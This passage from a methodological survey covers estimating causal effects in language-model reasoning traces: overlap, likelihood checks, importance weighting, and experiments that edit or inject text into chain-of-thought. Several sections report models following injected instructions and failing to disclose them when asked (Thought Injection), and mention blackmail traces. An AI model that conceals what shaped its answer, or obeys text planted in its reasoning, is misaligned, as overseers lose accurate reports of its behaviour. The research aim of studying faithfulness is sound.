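An experimenter who types a step s′ into a trace needs no positivity to estimate V(s′), the chance of a given answer after s′.

Overlap matters once we use that number to describe the model's own runs. Suppose that in the egg problem, the model writes 28 in place of 24 in one run out of a thousand, and that it uses three different wordings when it does. Multiplying each wording's share of these runs by the chance that the answer is still 19 gives the average:

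0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.305

An editor's clumsy sentence with the same error might leave a chance of 0.80. This value is correct for that sentence, but the sentence has zero weight in the average. We could infer the average from this value only by assuming that wording doesn't matter, which is false in this example.

Even with overlap, the choice of wording affects the result. If the editor types the second of the model's own wordings, the result is 0.35, which is only one of the terms in the average. To estimate the average, we have to draw wordings in the proportions the model uses, or correct for using other proportions. Both methods require edits that the model could have written.

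Whether a step has overlap also depends on the prefix, so matching the model's style is not enough. Macar and colleagues took sentences the model had written in other contexts and inserted them into its blackmail traces. The effects were about as small as those of handwritten sentences.

### Impossible text and improbable text

A language model turns a score z for each possible token into a probability with the *softmax* function:

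P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token, and therefore every string, has a positive probability. If the program samples directly from these probabilities, no text strictly violates positivity. But a step with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about once in a billion runs, which in practice is nearly as serious a problem as a strict violation.

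Top-p sampling creates strict violations of overlap by setting the probability of many tokens to zero. A single excluded token makes the whole string impossible. At a top-p of 0.95, the excluded tokens can hold up to 5% of the probability at each position, so a 20-token sentence that the same model wrote without top-p may have only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being possible with it.

A study should therefore check its edits under the sampling settings its conclusions apply to. The full softmax probabilities are still useful because they distinguish an edit that just missed the cutoff from one the model would essentially never write.

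### The dispute over removing input features

Researchers who study classifiers have argued about unnatural inputs for years. To find out how much a feature matters, they remove it (for example, one word in a review) and record how the prediction changes. Most models need a complete input, so the researchers must replace the removed feature with something. *Interventional* removal draws replacement values from the whole dataset, ignoring the features that remain. *Conditional* removal draws them from cases that match the remaining features, which keeps the input realistic.

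Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional removal with a simple example. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input. In the data, both inputs are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1, which is ½ above the average. The Shapley values divide this ½ between the two features:

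| Method of removal | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ¼ | ¼ |
| Interventional | ½ | 0 |

Conditional removal assigns credit to x₂, even though the function never uses it, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Janzing and colleagues point out that a program's inputs cause its output, and that we can set those inputs independently even when they are closely correlated in the world.

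Interventional removal also evaluates f at (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data. A flexible model may behave erratically there, though it is harmless for a function this simple. Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that includes gender produces pregnant men. They simulated an outcome that depended equally on five features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. When they shuffled one feature at a time, random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three. Linear regression ranked them correctly, and all the methods did so when the features were independent. Hooker and Mentch conclude that shuffling forces flexible models to extrapolate.

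Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that unrealistic inputs can hide what a model does on real ones. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then penalized it for depending on sex. The penalized model matched the original's predictions on 98.5% of the data, but interventional removal gave sex an importance of zero in the penalized model. Conditional removal gave similar explanations for both models.

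Frye and colleagues built outliers by changing the first five of 20 features, so they knew which features should rank highest. The interventional scores failed to rank these five highest in a quarter of cases when noise was minimal, and in two thirds when it was greatest. The conditional scores failed much less often.

Janzing and colleagues could reply that zero is correct for a model that no longer uses sex as an input, even if it recovers the same information from other inputs. The two sides mostly answer different questions, one about the function and the other about its behavior on realistic data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes this view and asks researchers to state which quantity they report. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise by restricting the interventional question to realistic inputs.

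Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a different argument against unnatural inputs in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, but if a placeholder token never appeared in training, the model's response to it depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. They concede that for a single trained model, the cause of a changed prediction is never in doubt, because the researcher replaced the features and the prediction changed.

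To address this, they trained classifiers on both complete inputs and inputs with words randomly removed. This raised accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points. One standard score for explanations fell by as much as 24 points, so unfamiliar inputs had probably inflated it. But training a reasoning model this way would change the system under study, so the results might not apply to the original model.

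Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words, using the loss of accuracy to judge how unfamiliar the resulting text was. Averaging over plausible replacement words often lost over 10 points more accuracy than the best method. Accuracy may be a poor guide to unfamiliarity, because a natural-sounding replacement can reverse the meaning of a review. Similarly, replacing a step in a trace may have a large effect because of what the new step asserts.

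This dispute largely carries over to reasoning traces. Janzing and colleagues object to letting the other features vary with the one we set, because a classifier's inputs do not cause each other. In a trace, however, each step influences the ones after it, so letting the model rewrite the suffix keeps the text natural without counting mere correlation as part of a step's effect. The objection still applies to text before the edit, because if we collected natural runs that contain the altered step, we would also be selecting the prefixes that tend to produce it.

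### Changing the odds of a step

Instead of forcing a treatment on everybody, we can ask what would happen if it became somewhat more common. Kennedy's *incremental intervention* multiplies the odds of treatment by a chosen number δ. If π is the original probability of treatment, the new probability is

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

With δ = 1.5, a probability of 50% becomes 60%, and 1% becomes about 1.5%. Probabilities of 0 and 1 do not change, so the intervention never requires a treatment that could not have occurred, and its effect can be estimated without assuming positivity. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, consider this especially useful for treatments repeated over time, where positivity is more likely to fail.

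Suppose that after a certain prefix, a model writes "Let me check this" 20% of the time. It answers correctly 90% of the time with the check and 60% of the time without it. These invented figures give the following results:

| δ | Chance of a check | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 63% |
| 1 (no change) | 20% | 66% |
| 2 | 33% | 70% |
| 5 | 56% | 77% |

We can compute the whole table from ordinary runs, without inserting any text into the trace, by giving runs that contain a check a weight of δ.

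The method extends to features that take more than two values. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) describes the intervention as an *exponential tilt*. If a(s) is a numerical feature of step s, such as the number of alternatives it considers, the tilted distribution is

P_λ(s | h) = P(s | h) · exp(λ · a(s)) / Σ P(t | h) · exp(λ · a(t))

The sum runs over all steps t that the model could write after the prefix h. If a(s) is 1 when s is a check and 0 otherwise, setting λ to the logarithm of δ gives Kennedy's formula.

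But these interventions are almost useless for studying rare steps. If the model checks its work in one run in a million, multiplying the odds of a check by five changes its accuracy by at most about four in a million, however useful checking is. Kennedy accepts a related limitation, that incremental effects are better for describing how outcomes vary with treatment than for recommending a treatment.

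Two papers from September 2026 apply the idea to text and video. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reanalyzed an experiment in which about 4,000 people read short arguments for supporting the Hong Kong protesters. The treatment was a sentence about an existing American commitment to Hong Kong, and its effect depended on where it appeared. Earlier sentences can nearly determine whether later ones contain the treatment, so Nakamura and Imai changed the odds of the treatment at each position instead of fixing a sequence of treatments.

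They calculate the original probability p from the earlier treatments alone, because they have to estimate the other relevant features of the text. As a result, they still need a weaker condition, *bounded relative overlap*. If π is the probability of treatment given those other features as well, there must be a constant c > 0 such that

π ≥ c · p and 1 − π ≥ c · (1 − p)

A researcher with access to a language model can condition on the entire prefix. Then π and p are the same, so the condition holds.

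The assumption of *sequential separability* transfers less easily. It requires that we can change the treatment without changing the other features of the same sentence that affect the outcome. Nakamura and Imai prove that this is possible only if every possible value of the treatment can occur with every possible value of those features. If every sentence that puts 28 eggs in the boxes is foreign to the model, we cannot separate the error from its foreignness. In such cases, Nakamura and Imai advise defining the treatment more broadly. For the egg problem, it would become "a wrong number that the model has reason to doubt", which is less interesting but describes the edit accurately.

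In *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments*, Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues (2026) examined 849 campaign advertisements in five-second segments. A candidate who is on screen in one segment is usually there in the next, so forcing the candidate to appear in every segment but one would create videos unlike any real advertisement. They instead estimated that raising the odds of an appearance would improve viewers' ratings. They also tested the method on 10,000 Super Mario levels, where Princess Peach's appearance had no effect on the computer-controlled player but tended to coincide with obstacles. Simpler methods found that her appearance increased the number of jumps, while theirs correctly found no effect.

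### Ranking an edit among the model's own steps

The most direct check on an edited step is its log-probability after the prefix h, which is the sum over its tokens:

ℓ(s | h) = Σ log P(token | h, earlier tokens of s)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. This number means little on its own because every long string is improbable. An ordinary 20-token sentence that averages one nat per token has a probability of e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion.

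An unusually high probability can also be a sign that the model would not have written a text. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 100 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 70 heads. Yet 100 heads would almost never come up, because so many other sequences have about 70. Similarly, text containing only the most likely tokens has a higher probability than nearly anything the model writes when it samples.

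We therefore need a comparison with the model's own writing. We can sample K steps from the same prefix, divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, and find where the edit ranks:

r = (1 + number of samples that score no higher than the edit) / (K + 1)

If 3 of 199 samples score no higher than the edit, the edit's rank r is 4/200, or 0.02. A step that came from the model would rank this low at most 2% of the time. Values very close to 1 suggest unusually predictable text. Over many edits, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the edits resemble the model's own steps.

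*TRIP* (2025) solves the same problem for tabular data. Shuffling any feature moves the data points some distance from the training data, even if the feature is independent of the others. The method therefore adds a feature that is independent by construction and tests whether shuffling the real features moves the points further than shuffling the added one.

### The suffix before and after the edit

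If the experiment keeps the suffix m, we also need to check whether m still fits after the edited step s′. We can compare its log-probability before and after the edit:

Δ = ℓ(m | h, s) − ℓ(m | h, s′)

The suffix is the same string in both terms, so its length and general improbability cancel out. Suppose the edit lowers the log-probability by an average of 0.05 nats per token. A token that had a probability of 0.60 now has 0.57, which nobody would notice. Over a suffix of 400 tokens, the total loss is

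400 × 0.05 = 20 nats

The model is then only e⁻²⁰ (about two billionths) times as likely to write this suffix after the edited step as after the original. No single token looks odd, but the suffix as a whole clearly belongs to the original step. In other cases, the loss is concentrated in one place. If the edit changes 24 to 28 but the suffix still begins with 24, the probability of that number might fall from 0.98 to 0.01, a loss of 4.6 nats.

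Ranking the suffix among fresh ones would probably miss the 20-nat loss. If each token's log-probability varies independently with a standard deviation of one nat, the total for 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 20 nats. The loss would then move a typical suffix down by only one standard deviation, to a rank of about 0.16. The before-and-after comparison is much more sensitive because it removes this variation.

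Some loss is normal even between two ordinary steps. In the seating example, the right count follows s 90% of the time and s′ 30% of the time, and the wrong count makes up the rest. The average loss for suffixes written after s is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.7) = 0.79 nats

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions of suffixes, so it is never negative. A small positive Δ is therefore no cause for concern. When Δ is 20, the direct effect is still well-defined, but it describes a combination of step and suffix that the model would almost never produce.

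### Importance weights and effective sample size

Suppose we have 100 traces from the seating example in which the model wrote s, and we want to know what would have happened after s′. We can reuse the suffixes if we weight each one by how much more or less often it would follow s′:

w = P(m | h, s′) / P(m | h, s)

The right count gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the wrong count gets 0.7/0.1, or 7. With 90 right counts and 10 wrong ones, the weights add up to 30 + 70 = 100. For each suffix, we ask the model for the answer after s′ and that suffix, which is correct 90% of the time with the right count and 20% with the wrong one. The weighted average is

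(30 × 0.90 + 70 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.41

This matches the true value of V(s′), but it depends heavily on only ten traces. The *effective sample size* shows how much information remains:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 100² / 500 = 20

The 100 reused traces give about as much information as 20 fresh ones. With long suffixes, reuse can lose almost all of the information. If the log-weights follow a normal distribution with a mean of −20, the effective sample size is about e⁻⁴⁰ times the actual sample size. Having the model write new suffixes after s′ would work far better.

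A large effective sample size can also be misleading. If we sample only ten traces, there is a 35% chance that all of them contain the right count. In that case every weight is one third, and the formula gives an effective sample size of ten out of ten. But the estimate is 0.90 instead of 0.41, because the sample contains no wrong counts. We can detect the problem from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is one third here.

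We can also limit the weights when designing the experiment. Asiaee recommends drawing a share 1 − α of the interventions from the target distribution and the rest from any other source, which keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α). If half of the replacement steps come from the model and half from an editor, the largest possible weight is 2. The editor can then focus on the errors we most want to study, and the weighted average still describes the model's own distribution.

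### Trimming changes the population

A common response to poor overlap is *trimming*, or discarding the cases where overlap is worst. This makes the estimate more stable but changes which cases it describes. Suppose we insert an arithmetic error into 100 problems. In 30 hard problems, the model might have made that error itself, and inserting it lowers accuracy by 40 points. In the other 70, the model would almost never make the error, and accuracy falls by only 5 points because the model usually recovers. The average effect is 15.5 points over all 100 problems and 40 points over the 30 that remain after trimming.

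Both numbers are correct for their own set of problems. The second may well be more useful, since it concerns errors that could happen, but it doesn't measure how the model uses its trace on easy problems. A study that trims cases should therefore report how many it dropped and how they differ from the rest.

*Clipping* keeps every case but caps the weights. In the seating example, a cap of 3 raises the effective sample size from 20 to 36 but moves the estimate from 0.41 to 0.55, because the wrong counts no longer get their full weight. Zhang and Cai warn that for text, trimming discards valid data without fixing the imbalance between the groups.

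### Likelihood checks in published studies

Studies of reasoning traces rarely seem to report how probable their edits are under the tested model. The clearest exception is Ye, Wong and colleagues' *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). They corrupted one step at a time, cut the rest of the trace, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They kept a corrupted version only if its length changed by at most two tokens and its perplexity rose by no more than a factor of 1.5 for grade-school arithmetic, or 3.5 for bracket matching and logic puzzles. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, using the natural log.

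This filter removes the most obviously broken text, but it is weaker than it sounds. A factor of 1.5 allows an average loss of 0.41 nats per token, or about 40 nats over 100 tokens, which is twice the loss in the suffix example. If the probability of a single number in a 100-token text drops from nearly 1 to one in a million, the text's perplexity rises by only 15%, and the text passes easily. In a 30-token text, the same drop raises perplexity by 58%, and the text narrowly fails.

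The different limits also complicate comparisons between tasks. On arithmetic, corruption removed more than 96% of the preference for the correct answer in two of the three models. On the logic puzzles, it removed 84% in one of those two models and 21% in the other, while the third, Gemma-2-9B, became more confident in the correct answer. These differences may be real, but the edits to the logic puzzles could also be much less plausible than the edits to the arithmetic. Ye and colleagues did not filter the paraphrases they used as controls, so the controls and the corrupted steps may differ in plausibility as well as in meaning.

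Nikankin and colleagues also set a likelihood limit when they pruned traces to a core. Other work uses likelihood for different purposes. *Answer Engineering* (2026) scores candidate edits by their likelihood under the model before inserting them, to steer the model's decisions. *InT* (2026) reports the probability of inserted corrections because training on text that is very unlikely under the model tends to go badly. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), two human annotators checked 120 altered traces for coherence and grammar. This check is useful when people will read the traces, but it does not measure overlap with the model's own writing.

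Likelihood is also a poor test of faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tried to identify unfaithful traces from their perplexity. On algebra problems with Llama-3.1-8B, this was right 49% of the time, compared with 82% for a test that inserted mistakes.

An edit with an unremarkable likelihood rank can still produce an unrepresentative response, because two steps with the same likelihood can differ in ways that affect the answer. If the model sometimes writes exactly that step itself, the measured response is what follows in those runs, but other wordings of the same error may lead to different responses. Trying many wordings and keeping the most probable one makes this worse, because that wording may be typical only in its likelihood. Likelihood also doesn't show whether the model will later correct the error. A model may correct its own mistakes too, so a correction is evidence that the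 edit is foreign to the model only if corrections are more common after the edit than after the same mistake in the model's own runs.

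## How models respond to edited reasoning

Models can react to edited reasoning in two ways that bias an estimate in opposite directions. A model may repair the edited step, so the step seems to matter less than it did in the original run. It may also follow an inserted sentence that it would never have written, so its reasoning seems to matter more than it usually does. Both reactions occurred in experiments from 2026.

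### One changed digit

Kang and colleagues studied the addition of two three-digit numbers because a model can often do this without writing anything down, which leaves open whether it uses the steps it writes. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its traces varied in format, so they generated 256 traces mechanically in one fixed format, with only the numbers differing. For 123 + 456, the working would be:

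123 + 456 = 123 + 400 + 50 + 6

123 + 400 = 523, 523 + 50 = 573, and 573 + 6 = 579.

The first experiment changed a digit in one number and recorded the next number the model wrote. If the second 523 becomes 623, the model should write 673 if it uses this number and 573 if it relies on something else. The model followed the edited number in 39.3% of cases, averaged over five steps. Both continuations often had substantial probability, so the edited number competed with other sources of the answer.

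The model followed the edit about half the time at the step where it only has to copy the final sum into "So the sum is 579". Kang and colleagues infer that in the other half, the model had already determined the answer independently of its trace. That inference is too strong, because "573 + 6" is still in the text and the model could have added the two numbers again.

In the second experiment, the model continued writing freely after the edit. With 12 possible edit positions in each trace, this produced 3,072 continuations. Kang and colleagues labeled 60 of them by hand and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label them all.

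| Response | What the model writes | Hand labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | It points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Override | It carries the error through the working, then states the correct sum | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| Recovery | It adds a step that brings the total back to the correct sum | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Follow-through | It carries the error into the final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |

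The 60 continuations come from only five addition problems, so the last column is probably the better guide to how common each response is. Both columns show that the final answer alone is a poor measure of whether the model uses its trace. Adding Mistakes, the 2023 test that checks whether an error changes the answer, would count 58 of the 60 as evidence that the model didn't depend on its trace. Yet a model that corrects an error in its trace is plainly reading it. Kang and colleagues also interpret the corrections cautiously, because a model that already has the correct sum could write "wait" merely to get back to it.

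### Editing inside the network

Kang and colleagues then looked for where in the computation the reaction occurs. A network processes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers stored at that token. They took the list from a run in which 623 was the correct intermediate sum, such as the run for 123 + 556, and substituted it for the list for 523 at one layer, instead of typing 623. For the second addition in the working (523 + 50), the model mostly used the replacement when it was made in layers 5 to 19. When the replacement was made in an earlier or later layer, the model mostly wrote the original number.

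A late replacement probably fails because the original number has already influenced the next sum. For the early layers, Kang and colleagues suggest that the network compares the number with its context, and that a mismatch reduces the number's influence in later layers. A replacement at layer 10 would come after this comparison.

They also considered whether later tokens perform the check by looking back at the early layers, which a replacement at layer 10 leaves intact. To test this, they replaced the lists at every layer up to a given one. The results were very similar, so the state of the edited token itself seems to be what matters. It is still possible that, by layer 10, the list from the run on 123 + 556 contains information about that problem as well as the number 623. The replacement would then supply supporting evidence that a typed digit lacks.

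The last experiment tests more directly whether the model discounts an edited number by drawing on other tokens. *Attention* is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, and an attention pattern records how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. If the model does discount the number this way, imposing an ordinary attention pattern should restore the number's influence. Kang and colleagues recorded patterns from 20 other addition problems, with and without edits, and imposed them on the 256 edited traces. The results are again for the second addition.

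| Attention patterns | Edited number followed |
|---|---|
| The model's own, free to react to the edit | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from unedited traces | 73.3% |
| Frozen, from edited traces | 14.7% |

The third condition controls for the effect of freezing. If any borrowed pattern made the model copy the latest number, patterns from edited traces would also have raised the rate, but they lowered it slightly. The control works only because the patterns come from other problems. Imposing an edited trace's own pattern on it would change nothing, so it couldn't reveal damage from the procedure.

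In mediation analysis terms, the attention pattern mediates the effect of the edited number on the next sum. The 21.1% reflects the total effect of the edit, and the 73.3% is close to a direct effect with attention kept as it would be without the edit. The total effect is smaller because the shift in attention works against the direct effect.

Kang and colleagues also investigated how the network marks an edited number. They took a direction in the network's activations that earlier research had linked to backtracking, called it "doubt", and subtracted it from the edited number's activations at layer 12. The model then followed the number 56.6% of the time, while random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect. However, the average difference in activations between edited and unedited numbers was small and almost unrelated to the doubt direction. Reducing doubt evidently makes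 the model rely more on a number, but that doesn't show that an edit works by increasing doubt. They call the result inconclusive.

### Does the edit change the mechanism?

Kang and colleagues conclude that measuring the effect of a step alters the mechanism behind that effect. This can't be true of the network as a whole, because an edit leaves its function unchanged and the attention patterns are part of that function. The experiments do rule out a simpler causal model, in which each sum depends only on the sum just before it:

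next sum = v + 50

Here v is the second 523. If this equation described a separate mechanism in Pearl's sense, it would still hold when we set v to 623, and the model would write 673. The model did so only 21.1% of the time, so the equation does not describe a separate mechanism.

On unedited traces, the equation always gives the right number, but so do several others. The first 523 would serve as well as the second, and 573 also follows from the question. To separate these sources, Kang and colleagues edited them in different combinations:

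| Edited text | Edited number followed |
|---|---|
| The first 523 | 9.4% |
| The second 523 | 21.1% |
| The second 523 and the "123 + 400" just before the first | 52.7% |
| Both copies of 523 | 100% |

When both copies were changed, the model used the new value every time, even though the trace then claimed that 123 + 400 = 623. In this case, the model therefore reacts to a conflict between two numbers that would normally agree, not to every false statement or edit. If we treat the intermediate result as one variable that appears in two places, it fully determines the next sum, and editing one copy sets only half of the variable.

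Redundancy is thus a serious rival explanation for the low rate after a single edit, but it doesn't fully account for the result with frozen attention. With attention patterns from unedited traces, the second copy alone determined the next number 73.3% of the time. This suggests that the second copy supplies most of the information in an ordinary run, and that the other sources take over when there is a conflict. These sources are more like a backup assassin who fires only if the first one doesn't than like two rocks that hit the bottle together. In this sense, the edit changes which route the information takes, and 21.1% understates what the number contributes in an unedited run.

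Researchers who disable parts of networks have seen similar compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is disabled, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes this repair as imperfect and noisy, but finds it across the full range of text used in training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensating components always respond in proportion to how far their input has moved, rather than switching on when another component fails. On this account, a deletion can't reveal the proportional response because it tests only one distance.

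Changing a digit is also only a single test. The competing probabilities in the first experiment fit a shifting balance better than a switch, but a series of graded edits would be needed to distinguish the two.

No text would make the network combine one problem's attention with another problem's numbers, so the 73.3% measured with frozen patterns also has an overlap problem. The control with edited patterns makes general disruption an unlikely cause of the increase, but there is some disruption. At the first addition, edited patterns led the model to write seemingly random numbers. At the step that copies the final sum, both kinds of pattern made the model follow the edit less often than it did with free attention. Kang and colleagues think that freezing damages the computation there, and that the model can still reach the original answer because that answer has more sources. The other steps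 mostly showed a weaker version of the main result.

The task is also narrow. Alternative routes to the answer are easy to find in three-digit addition, but a harder problem may have none. Kang and colleagues expect similar reactions on harder problems because each step is still easy, but they have not tested this. The format also matters. Under two other prompts, the model followed edits to most steps either nearly always or hardly ever, and so did a small DeepSeek model, so a low rate in one format is weak evidence about the rate in another.

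### The model's own mistakes

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, come closest to comparing how often models repair inserted errors with how often they repair their own. The researchers had GPT-5 write an opening with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, for each problem in two mathematics benchmarks. Three DeepSeek-R1 models and one Qwen3 model then continued from these openings.

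In 55% to 78% of cases on the grade-school problems, the R1 models' reasoning ended in a wrong result but their final answer was correct. In one example, the trace ends with $20, and the model then answers $18. The R1 models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7%, and in another 20.1% it gave the right answer after wrong reasoning. Counting only explicit corrections would therefore miss most of the repairs in the R1 models and about a third of those in Qwen3-4B.

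When the same models wrote their own traces, at most 1.9% of cases had a wrong trace and a right answer. Wrong traces were rare, so the relevant figure is the share of wrong traces that ended in a right answer. For the R1 models on grade-school problems, this share works out to about 7% to 11%, still far below the rate after an inserted error.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models silently detect inserted errors. They found the same pattern on new problems that could not have been in the training data, and when they hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. But problem difficulty confounds their comparison with unedited runs. A model's own errors occur mostly on problems it finds hard, where it has little chance of reaching the right answer another way, whereas GPT-5 also inserted errors into easy problems. Some of the gap must come from this difference, and only comparing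 the same error on the same problem would show how much.

### Detecting an edit and resisting it

A model can return to its usual answer without being able to say that someone changed its text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures these two abilities separately. *Detection* means that, when asked, the model correctly says it did not write some of the earlier text attributed to it. *Resistance* means that the model moves away from the position in the inserted text and back toward its usual behavior, whether or not it mentions the insertion.

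Their benchmark has 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which it always made the same choice. This left 346 to 673 questions for each of eight models. They then inserted text arguing for or against the model's preference into its reasoning, the start of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation.

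Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were. It never flagged its own text. Detection was highest for inserted reasoning, where the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text was 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It resisted 48.6% of these insertions.

Across all models, places and directions, detection and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08. In Opus 4.5, they came apart in about a third of trials or more:

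| Place of the inserted text | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it but did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers ask. With the most effective prompt, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. This rate may be partly an artifact, because the researchers couldn't write into the model's private reasoning and instead opened a visible thinking block in its reply, which the model rarely does for casual questions. In this condition, it cited an odd structure like this in 97% of its explanations for suspecting tampering. The 0% false-positive rate does rule out a general habit of answering "not me". *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) records models' unprompted reactions instead of asking directly, because models tend to say yes when asked whether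 they noticed a change.

Open models do much worse at detection. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four of them with six kinds of edit. The models did no better than chance without a warning that their reasoning might have been changed, and usually only slightly better than chance with one. When told that a step had been inserted, they located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one benchmark if it was irrelevant, but they found deleted or reworded steps in fewer than 10% of cases. They were about as good at detecting edits in other models' traces as in their own, which suggests that they recognize abnormal reasoning in general rather than departures from their own style.

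However, a model can resist an edit without detecting it, so a failed detection test does not rule out resistance. In the preference benchmark, resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed the model's preference. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high for opposing text as for agreeing text, depending on the model. For example, if a model resisted 3% of agreeing insertions, an odds ratio of 32.4 would mean that it resisted about 50% of opposing ones. Having another model reword the text made the Claude models much more likely to flag it but had little consistent effect on resistance.

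The effect of direction comes partly from how resistance is measured. To resist text that agrees with its preference, a model has to abandon the choice it made seven times out of seven. Any model with a stable preference and some freedom to return to it will therefore resist opposing text more, even if it does not detect that the text is foreign. Wang and colleagues also attribute much of the resistance to such stable tendencies.

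This matters for tests of reasoning because the typical edit is an opposing one, an error chosen to point to a different answer. If the model already tends strongly toward one answer, it will often return to it, even if the edit convincingly imitates the model's style.

### Inserted instructions

Other insertions meet very little resistance. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, introduced a method called Thought Injection. The questions asked for lists on which one item almost always appears, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the inserted hint told the model to leave this item out. A "plausible" hint gave a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. An "extreme" hint declared a hatred of humans, partly in capital letters. The table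 shows how often the item still appeared:

| Model | No hint | Plausible hint | Extreme hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

Two of the three models followed the extreme hints more often than the plausible ones, even though the extreme hints are far more foreign, so foreign text doesn't always lead to resistance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of foreignness, though, because the extreme hints also repeat the instruction more forcefully. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models cited the extreme hint in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases and the plausible one in 14.2% to 70.9%. A model's own account is therefore a poor way to tell whether an insertion affected it.

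The results show that text inside the reasoning block can change an answer, but they probably exaggerate how much ordinary reasoning does so. Each hint contains an explicit instruction about the answer, which most reasoning steps do not. The questions also have no correct answer that the model could check the hint against. The researchers chose them because the expected item was almost certain to appear, so its frequency had a lot of room to fall.

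A case study in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* suggests the same thing. DeepSeek-R1 left Abraham Lincoln off a list of important presidents whether the hint was in the user's message, the system prompt or the reasoning, although it described the omission as its own decision only when the hint was in the reasoning. Much of the measured effect may simply be obedience to an instruction, wherever it appears.

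### The direction of the bias

Suppose that when a model writes a certain wrong step itself, its answer changes with probability f. A researcher types the same step instead. In a share r of runs, the model repairs the edit because it is foreign, and the answer stays the same. In a share e, the typed text changes the answer because it is foreign, for instance by confusing the model. In the remaining runs, the model treats the step as its own. If these reactions are unrelated to what would otherwise have happened in a run, then

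Measured effect = (1 − r − e) · f + e

Measured effect − f = e · (1 − f) − r · f

Repairs lower the estimate most when the true effect is large, and confusion raises it most when the true effect is small. With r and e both at 0.3, a true effect of 0.8 would appear as 0.62, and a true effect of 0.2 would appear as 0.38. The two errors cancel when the true effect is 0.5. Such an experiment would make important and unimportant steps look more alike than they are.

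Inserting obvious errors into easy calculations probably leads us to underestimate the influence of ordinary reasoning, because the model can check the step and reach the answer in other ways. Kang and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both found that models often repair such errors. Inserting instructions on questions of taste probably leads us to overestimate that influence, mainly because the inserted content is unusual, so the overestimate isn't evidence of a large e. A model that had written "I should avoid Einstein" itself might well omit him just as often.

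In many experiments, we can't tell which way the bias goes because r and e are unknown. Counting explicit corrections doesn't give us r, since the count includes corrections the model would have made anyway and misses silent repairs. Comparisons between models have the same problem because a model that seems to depend less on its reasoning may only be better at repairing errors. If a model never makes the mistake on its own, we have no runs from which to estimate f, so even the sign of the bias depends on an assumption about what the model would have done.

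## Resampling from the model's own distribution

Resampling avoids the main problem with edited text because the model writes the alternative to a step. The researcher cuts the trace before the step, lets the model continue many times, and compares those runs with runs that continue after the original step. All the text is on-policy, so the model has no outside edits to correct. But the researcher cannot control what the alternative says, and the model often repeats the original step's content, either immediately or a few sentences later.

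### The procedure

For a trace with steps s₁, s₂ and so on, the basic procedure is:

1. Cut the trace just before s₁ and sample N continuations, each running to a final answer.
2. Record the share that end in the answer of interest. This share estimates V at that point.
3. Restore s₁, cut just before s₂, and repeat to the end of the trace.

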